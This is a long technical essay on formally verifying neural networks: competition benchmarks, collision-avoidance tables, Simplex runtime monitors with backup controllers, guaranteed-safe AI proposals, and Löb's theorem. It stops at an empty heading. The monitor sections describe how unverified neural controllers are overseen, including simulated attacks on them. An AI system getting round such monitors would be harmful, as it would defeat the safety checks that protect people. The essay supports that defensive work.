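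Straight-line bounds can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, because the two x terms cancel. The line αz is a lower bound for any slope α from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN, which placed first in VNN-COMP 2026, adjusts such lines to make the final bound as tight as it can, and splits when that isn't enough.

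Sometimes even the best linear bounds are not enough. In the puzzle network, the best linear upper bound on ReLU(2a − 1) is a, so the lower bound for a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 everywhere. The bounds can't exclude a = ½, which satisfies every clause without being true or false. Splitting the range of a at ½ solves this. In the lower half the expression equals a, so it is 0 only if a = 0. In the upper half it equals 1 − a, so it is 0 only if a = 1. Each split fixes one variable, so the verifier has to search through assignments of true and false.

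The search needs to split only on undecided neurons, which are active for some inputs in the range and inactive for others. With n undecided neurons, it may have to check 2ⁿ cases.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The standard test for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advisory for each encounter and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the horizontal part of that table at over 2 gigabytes even after heavy thinning, while a current flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table.

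The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The controller selects the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and how soon the aircraft will be at the same height.

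Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the advisory not be "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 test instances.

In the early work, verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 instances. They proved the property in 139 and refuted it in 47 by finding a specific encounter in which the network breaks it. About a quarter of the instances therefore exposed either an error in a network or a property that was too strict.

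In the worst case, 300 undecided neurons would require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds on the first instance in the results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds but never splits, completed 54 of the 139 proofs. Splitting is therefore necessary for most of these properties, but good bounds keep the search small.

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which concern small changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528. This result contradicts the claim in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) that exact verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

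Their claim would be fair if it concerned broad properties of large networks. A proof for VGG-16 covers only small changes to one image, for which most neurons are probably fixed as active or inactive from the start, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a range of encounters. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. On two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within the time limit. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that were easy to verify.

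### Rounding and unchecked proofs

Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but hardware rounds after each operation. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + 100,000,000) and the output layer then subtracts 100,000,000. For x between 0 and 1, the exact output is x, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the addition loses x and the output is always 0.

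Training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but small discrepancies are normal because computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results.

The competition's organisers faced this problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specification's limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. If a property covered inputs up to 1, for example, an input slightly above 1 could count as a refutation even though the property was true, so one tool's proof and another's refutation could both be counted as correct.

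Since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output breaks the property, the refutation stands, and it counts against any tool that claimed a proof. A wrong answer costs 150 points, while a right one earns 10.
- If the output falls short of breaking the property by at most 0.0001, the refutation earns full points but doesn't count against anybody's proof.
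- Otherwise the refutation is wrong.

At least one case in the results seems to fall under the middle rule. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark of 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and 16 refutations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 refutations. At least one instance must therefore have counted as both proved and refuted, and no tool lost points. Whether the network violates the property on such an instance may depend on which machine runs it.

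Ladner and colleagues concede that the new rule doesn't solve the problem, since their reference program also rounds. A verifier can solve it by including the rounding errors in its bounds, as Astrée does. PyRAT's developers say their tool does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier can also prove a stricter limit. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact output stays below 1.49 guarantees that the computed output stays below 1.5.

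Running the network easily exposes a wrong refutation, but the competition has no comparable check for proofs. The organisers can detect a false proof only if they know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. ACT may have a better method for such networks. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT incurred ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

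The runner-up, Vibecheck, raises a similar issue. Its developers created it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it incurred no penalties in the regular part of the contest. A language model wrote the verifier itself, not a proof for a trusted checker, so an error in the verifier's code could produce a false proof that goes undetected. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

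### From single advisories to aircraft that stay apart

A correct proof of all ten properties would not show that two aircraft avoid a collision, because each property concerns a single advisory. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, each at 200 feet per second, from 12,000 feet apart. The network on one of them never returns "clear of conflict", as the property requires, but alternates every second between "strong left" and "strong right". If each turn changes the heading by 3 degrees, that aircraft's heading swings between 0 and 3 degrees off its original course, and it drifts sideways by only about 5 feet per second. When the two meet after 30 seconds, it has moved less than 160 feet sideways. Aviation authorities count a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near mid-air collision.

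A refuted property doesn't prove that a collision is possible, because the network may give one wrong advisory at long range and correct it a second later without endangering anyone.

A verifier has to include the motion of the aircraft to settle the matter. One approach encloses all reachable states pass by pass, alternating between the network and the plant. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a category for such systems in *ARCH-COMP*, another annual competition, with plants that follow differential equations. Christensen and colleagues report that Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop avoidance properties in 2019 for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advisories. They also cite a 2023 comparison that found that no existing tool for air-to-air collision avoidance was both complete and scalable.

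The other approach turns the closed-loop question into a one-pass question by means of an invariant. Suppose a small network sets the power u of the tank heater from the temperature x, and the temperature a minute later is x′:

u = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − 80)/10)
x′ = x + 3u − 1

The heater runs at full power up to 80 degrees and is off at 90 degrees and above. We want to show that if x is at most 90, so is x′.

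1. If x is at most 80, then u = 1 and x′ = x + 2, which is at most 82.
2. If x is between 80 and 90, then u = (90 − x)/10 and x′ = 0.7x + 26, which is at most 89.

By induction, a tank that starts at or below 90 degrees never exceeds 90. Because the plant's formula is linear, we can add it to the network as another layer and give the combined network to a one-pass verifier. Intervals alone would give a bound of 92 degrees and cause a false alarm, but the split at 80 degrees is enough for the proof.

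For most plants, no simple limit on one variable is an invariant. Engineers then train a second network, a certificate, whose output marks a region of states. A verifier has to show that the region contains no bad state and that the system can't leave it. The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve tests this on 12 networks, each of which combines a certificate, a controller and a model of the plant, with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving these properties for six networks and refuting them for the other six. Each proof holds for unlimited time. This is possible despite undecidability because the verifier only has to check a certificate it is given.

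A related benchmark concerns a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Its certificate is a quantity that has to shrink on each pass, much like the one in the heater's liveness proof. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12. However, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs hold for that network, and applying them to a real quadrotor requires a separate bound on the difference between the network and the quadrotor's actual motion.

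These are real closed-loop guarantees, but for systems with at most six state variables.

### Correcting a network with a table

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, avoid most of this difficulty by checking every case in advance. Their "safety net" applies to a network that replaces a table of advisories:

1. Train the network on the whole table. Overfitting, usually a fault, does no harm here, because the network will never need to generalise beyond the table.
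2. Run the network on each entry and compare its advisory with the correct one.
3. Store every entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the smaller table first, and use the network only if the entry isn't there.

The combined system agrees with the original table on every entry no matter how inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network needs a longer correction table.

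For HCAS, the 40 networks were right on 99.65 percent of about 2.2 million entries, and the system took up 4.76 mebibytes (MiB). For VCAS, nine networks were right on 97.77 percent of about 36 million entries, and the system took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the corrections. Computing each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation, and the aircraft needs only one answer per second.

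Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB that the ACAS Xu table needs. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft. A plain array with one byte per entry would hold all the HCAS advisories in about 2 MiB and all the VCAS advisories in about 35 MiB, so in both cases the safety net is larger than the table it is meant to compress. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The method may still save space for the full ACAS Xu, where they expect over a billion entries in each part of the table, but they haven't built that version.

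The guarantee also covers only the table's entries. For states between entries, the system uses the nearest one, and HCAS has only 41 values for a full circle of bearings, about one every 9 degrees. An earlier design by Damour and colleagues (2021) formally verified agreement over whole boxes of continuous states, though only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to conflict. Neither guarantee shows that following the table keeps aircraft apart, which depends on the table and on how pilots and aircraft respond.

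### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. A proposed third issue, which extends the guidance to artificial intelligence in general, was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote their paper.

The second issue extends the usual development process with steps for training a model and checking the trained model. According to Christensen and colleagues, an applicant must verify the model against its requirements, show that it behaves stably throughout its operating conditions, and give a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose for large networks. The proposed third issue splits the objective of bounding this difference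 in performance into two, with one bound established before training and the other afterwards.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets the objective with a bound of zero, because the developers have tested every possible input. The tests cover every input on the grid, but EASA asks about the whole continuous range of operating conditions and hasn't said that checking a grid is enough.

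Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some learned components into the conventional process up to level C, including one that recognises runway signs, but that standard verification methods are insufficient for levels A and B.

Levy and Perl propose statistical certification instead of formal verification. Their method, RoMA, feeds a network randomly disturbed inputs and estimates how often the network fails, without using its weights. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact rates by less than 1 percent, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

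This is useful for comparing networks but falls well short of what a flight-control system needs. Levy and Perl cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours for such systems. Showing by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion, with 95 percent confidence, takes about three billion trials without a failure. RoMA needs far fewer because it fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores and estimates the failure rate from that distribution. But rare failures lie in the distribution's far tail, where there are few or no samples to test the fit, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that some kinds of input don't follow a normal distribution.

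## Runtime monitors, backup controllers and the model of the world

Neither proof nor sampling yet gives a large neural network the assurance that flight control requires. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and put a small, verified component between it and the plant. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and has these parts:

- a main controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified;
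- a backup controller, which is simpler and only has to keep the plant safe;
- a runtime monitor, which watches the plant and hands control to the backup while recovery is still possible.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system the US Air Force had installed less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

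The monitor only needs a limit on how much damage the main controller can do before the next check. It doesn't need a proof of what that pilot would do, which nobody could have given in advance. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle, and neither are the large resources that an always-correct check before execution would need.

### What has to be proved

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore can't wait for a violation. It has to keep the plant inside a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can still prevent one. This requires three proofs:

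1. From every recoverable state, the backup keeps the plant safe indefinitely.
2. The monitor detects every approach to the edge of the recoverable set.
3. The switch takes effect before the plant crosses that edge.

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), turned this into a general rule and proved the rule in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, and G a condition under which the backup can safely take over. The whole system always satisfies S if:

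- at the start S holds, and so does M or G;
- whenever the main controller runs from a safe state, with at most τ seconds between checks, S holds at every moment, and so does M or G;
- starting from G, the backup preserves S for as long as it runs.

The main controller can remain a black box, apart from physical limits such as its top speed. A second version of the rule lets the main controller take over again, but also requires M to hold whenever the backup hands control back.

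### When a car has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The monitor measures speed and distance every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the main controller may accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s².

1. If the monitor leaves the main controller in charge, the next chance to brake comes 0.1 seconds later. In the worst case the car accelerates all that time and covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
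2. Its speed is then 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
3. Stopping from speed v at 5 m/s² takes v²/10 metres, which is 20.2²/10 = 40.804 metres.
4. The total is 2.01 + 40.804 = 42.814 metres.

The monitor must therefore hand over unless the gap is more than 42.814 metres. Rounding to the nearest tenth would set the threshold at 42.8 metres, which is 14 millimetres too short, so an engineer should round up to 42.9.

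The car needs only 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but a monitor with a threshold of 40 metres would be unsafe. If the gap were just over 40 metres at one check, it could be 37.99 metres at the next, with the car at 20.2 m/s. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 5.3 m/s.

With the correct threshold, the gap at the next check is more than 40.804 metres, which is enough to stop. The same calculation works for any current speed, so "the gap is at least the stopping distance" is an invariant. Any further delay raises the threshold, by 4.04 metres if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the car holds its speed during that time.

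One of the examples from Langley shows how easily such a formula can be wrong in print. A drone follows another and has to brake before it gets too close. Suppose the follower is 10 m/s faster and can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks once a second. The formula printed in the paper lets the follower carry on until the gap is only 7.5 metres more than the minimum. But the follower needs 10 metres to lose its extra speed, and it can close another 10 before the next check. PVS checks the formulas in its own files, not the published ones, so an engineer should take the condition from the files.

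### Barrier certificates

For the car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10. A state is recoverable if h is at least 0, because under full braking the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so h stays constant.

A function like h is called a barrier certificate. It is negative in every bad state, and it can't go from positive to negative while the backup is running. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* presents Bb-Simplex, a method that automatically derives the monitor's switching condition from the certificate. The method uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how far h can fall before the next check, based on h's rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on.

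In the car example, h falls at 28 metres per second if the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s. Over 0.1 seconds it falls by 2.8 metres, which gives a threshold of 42.8 metres. The next term adds the missing 14 millimetres. A sound method therefore has to include a bound on the terms it drops.

The researchers tested Bb-Simplex on simulated microgrids (small local power networks) with neural networks as the main controllers. The microgrids stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller and the method had only an approximate model with a known error bound. On average, the monitor took over from an unsafe controller only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

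### A backup that nobody has verified

Finding a certificate is hard for plants with many variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore avoid proving anything about the backup in advance. In their design the backup proposes a plan at each step, and a decision module checks the plan:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
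2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends in a command that the plant can repeat forever. For the car, this could be "do as the main controller wants for 0.1 seconds, then brake, then stand still".
3. The decision module simulates the sequence, or encloses all reachable states if the plant is subject to disturbances. If the sequence is safe forever, the module stores it in place of the old one.
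4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module keeps the rest.

If the check fails or takes too long, the plant follows the old sequence, which the decision module has already approved. The system always has a safe sequence stored, so it stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module is sound.

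Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are optimal. An optimal decision module accepts every sequence that is safe forever. No module can do that where reachability is undecidable, so any module will reject some safe sequences, and the main controller will lose control more often than necessary.

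In one test, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16s across a circle at the same time. On their own, the networks caused a collision. With the decision module, all the aircraft got across and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

### Altering a command instead of replacing it

Passengers won't enjoy a car whose only remedy is full braking. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the one the main controller wants. Such a filter might require that h never falls faster than its own value per second, so that h can approach 0 but not cross it. At 20 m/s, this limits the acceleration to 5 × (h/20 − 1) m/s²:

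| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s², the car's maximum |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0, so the car may hold its speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s², half braking |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s², full braking |

The filter starts to act at 68 metres instead of 42.8, but gently. (The table assumes continuous checking, so checking every 0.1 seconds would require an extra margin.)

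Early intervention can make a system less safe if people respond by turning it off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

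ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as placing most of the burden of verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so that an operator can use a main controller that wouldn't pass conventional certification. The standard also allows several backups, for instance one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. Researchers are still working out how best to combine the backups when an aircraft is about to violate two of these limits at once.

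### Two systems on a laboratory floor

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built and measured two such systems. In each, a hypervisor (a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems) divides one chip into two isolated halves. The neural network runs in one half, while the monitor and backup controller run in the other, which is the only half that can command the motors.

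In the first system, the network balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor computes an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the network at 0.1, and the gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching. After a strong push, the monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance.

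The controller has to send a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, getting one from the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest response met the deadline by less than 0.03 milliseconds, and a longer test might well include one that misses it. The monitor can handle a late response because it also checks whether a fresh command has arrived.

The pendulum's monitor doesn't satisfy the third proof obligation because it checks only the current state, whereas the car's monitor calculates the worst state at the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs this prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and they never saw a failure. They also tested points on the edge of the estimated set, varying the numbers in the model by 5 percent, and found that the backup could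 recover from all of them, which is good evidence but not a proof.

The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor and measures distances with a laser scanner. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one scanner period of 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, so that it could request 2 m/s. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

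The attack shows that the monitor can handle bad commands. It doesn't rule out an intruder breaking out of the network's half of the chip. Preventing that depends on the hypervisor, and three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes it.

### Where the guarantee fails

Some plants have no safe state to fall back on. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup controller needs a manoeuvre such as circling that the aircraft can continue until help arrives. Even for a car, stopping is safe only in some places. A car that stops on a level crossing satisfies the monitor's specification but is not safe.

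Sensor errors can also make the monitor act too late. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 3 metres, the monitor may hand over 3 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at up to 5.5 m/s. Subtracting the largest possible error from each reading solves this, but only if that error is known. A failed sensor can also make the backup dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a fault in the navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and doesn't intervene if one of them has failed.

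Finally, the plant may not behave like its model. On a wet road the brakes might achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5. If the monitor hands over at the last moment, with the car 40.804 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.2 m/s, the car hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumes dry-road braking.

Engineers can put the uncertainty into the model. If braking may be anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², the monitor has to hand over at 2.01 + 20.2²/6, or about 70 metres. The guarantee then covers wet roads, but still not ice. The drawback is that the monitor intervenes 27 metres earlier on dry roads.

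### Checking the model while the system runs

A monitor can also check whether the plant still behaves as its model predicts. The best-known method is ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014. It takes a model that has been proved safe and derives a test of whether the model could have moved from one measured state to the next in the time between them. As long as the measurements pass, the observed states form a possible run of the model, and the safety proof applies to them. If a measurement fails, the proof no longer applies and the backup controller takes over.

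Suppose the car brakes fully for 0.1 seconds from 20.2 m/s. The original model predicts a speed of 19.7 m/s. If the measured speed is 19.9 m/s, the brakes are slowing the car at only 3 m/s², and the test fails.

In this case the warning comes too late, because the car now needs 66 metres to stop and has less than 39. Such a check can show that the model has been right so far, but not that it will be right during a manoeuvre the car hasn't tried. Braking lightly a minute earlier would have helped by revealing the wet road.

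### Proofs about AI in an open world

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from vehicles to general AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only way to keep very capable AI under control. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

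*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and others, sets out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model plays the same role as the plant model in control engineering.

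Critics object that nobody can make the world model good enough. For a car, a few numbers describe the plant. To prove that a DNA sequence will never harm anyone, a verifier might need a model of the human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A model also needs data about the present state of the world, and mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For misinformation, it isn't clear whose minds the model should include. Critics also ask how a buyer would know that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

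Defenders reply that this attacks a much stronger claim than the one they make. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens needs no model of the body, because its specification only requires comparing sequences. They are right, and such a machine would be useful. But the proof is possible because the specification leaves out part of the danger, including any new pathogen that isn't on the list.

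Another reply is that a world model need not be exact. The braking model only assumes a limit on the car's acceleration and doesn't predict how the main controller will drive. A world model could likewise give ranges or bounds on probabilities. This works if somebody can justify the bounds. Physics limits how fast a car can accelerate, but there is no comparable limit on what a reader might do with a chatbot's answer. A monitor using a bound wide enough to be true would probably reject nearly every answer.

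The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Language models have become much better at writing proofs, but critics argue that the difficulty lies earlier, in the model of the world and the specification.

The objection seems to me decisive against guarantees that an AI system will never cause harm in the world at large, but weak against guarantees for particular devices and programs. Like the heater's stuck sensor, it has nothing to do with undecidability.

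### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest public attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA compared the intended guarantees to those for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

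The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million intended for that team now goes towards open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

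ARIA dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity first. The current *Safeguarded AI* call is for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break that software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme as evidence that this can work. In that programme, verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter.

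ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not the critics' arguments. But it moves the programme towards problems where those arguments are weaker, because a firewall's specification mostly concerns other software. Physical systems remain a later goal, and one design Ammann mentions for them is a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. She also plans for monitors that check observations against the model of the environment. She considers it unsolved how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

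## Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Airbus's unit proofs and the proof of NASA's rule for runtime monitors both depend on programs that check proofs. Engineers can prove much of such a checker correct too, but because of a theorem about arithmetic, a proof that the checker's logic is consistent always needs an assumption from outside that logic.

### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

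Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. They state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors, and they define addition and multiplication one step at a time. They also allow induction, which means that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

PA's axioms mention only numbers, but a computer already stores any text, including a proof, as one long binary number. Checking whether text number y is a proof of sentence number x is a finite computation, and PA can describe computations step by step. So "some number encodes a PA proof of P" is itself a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write it as □P. With → for "if … then", the box obeys three rules, called the derivability conditions:

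- D1: If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite text, so PA can reproduce the computation that checks it. D2 holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together give a proof of Q. D3 is D1 stated and proved within PA.

Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic (PA) believes, for every statement P, that if PA proves P, then P is true. This is written □P → P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA can prove this implication only when it already proves P.

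Kurt Gödel proved the most famous case in 1931. His second incompleteness theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it can't prove that PA contains no proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The same is true of any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof needs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Let F(x) be the formula "if putting the number x into formula number x gives a provable sentence, then P". Let k be F's own number, and let ψ be F(k). Putting k into formula number k gives ψ itself, so ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P. Programs that work with a copy of their own text use the same construction.

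Now suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → P), by the construction of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. ψ, because line 7 is equivalent to ψ.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by D1.
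10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves □P → P, where □P means "P has a PA proof", then PA proves P. For example, PA can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture has a PA proof, then it is true" only if PA can prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking P to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing "⊥ has no proof". If PA proved this sentence, it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent.

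The program `q`, which searches for its own certificate and misbehaves if it finds one, illustrates this limit. We proved `q` safe by assuming that its verifier is sound. If the certificates are PA proofs, PA can prove "if PA is consistent, `q` is safe", but it can prove neither that PA is consistent nor that `q` is safe.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including that one.

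### Verifying HOL Light in HOL Light

A proof checker can fail because the program applies the rules of its logic incorrectly or because the logic itself is inconsistent. Ruling out the first is an ordinary verification problem, which Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent us from solving, but proving that the logic is consistent requires a stronger system. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of mathematics, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but proving that ZF is consistent requires a system stronger than ZF.

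HOL Light is a theorem prover with a kernel of about 400 lines. The rest of the program may look for proofs by any method, but only the kernel can create an object of the type "theorem". In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used the prover to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. Because Gödel's theorem ruled out the result he would ideally have wanted, he proved two similar ones:

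- HOL Light without its axiom of infinity is consistent. The proof uses ordinary HOL Light.
- Full HOL Light is consistent. The proof uses HOL Light with an extra axiom about large sets.

Both proofs interpret each type in the logic as a set. The logic has two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and for any two types it has a type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, a set with one element can serve as the individuals. Every type is then finite, so any infinite set is large enough to hold all of them, and full HOL Light proves that an infinite set exists.

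With the axiom of infinity, the set of individuals must be infinite, like the set of natural numbers. The functions from numbers to truth values form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to truth values form an even larger one, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that any set is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison added an axiom that provides one. ZF proves that such a set exists, so the new axiom is a modest assumption. The two proofs are otherwise almost identical.

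The first result is still useful because it covers the errors that had actually occurred. Harrison reports that almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming variables, and that these bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its argument x, a truth value, and return a different variable that is also called x but has an unspecified type. If someone then sets that type to "truth value", the two variables become the same, and the function returns its argument. To prevent this, the kernel has to rename one of the variables first. Harrison proved that its rather complicated renaming procedure is correct.

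His model left out the rules for making definitions. It also left out a known loophole in OCaml, the kernel's programming language, that let other code alter strings inside objects the kernel was supposed to protect. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later added definitions in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also implemented the kernel in another language, CakeML, and proved that this implementation follows the logic.

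### Coq and Lean

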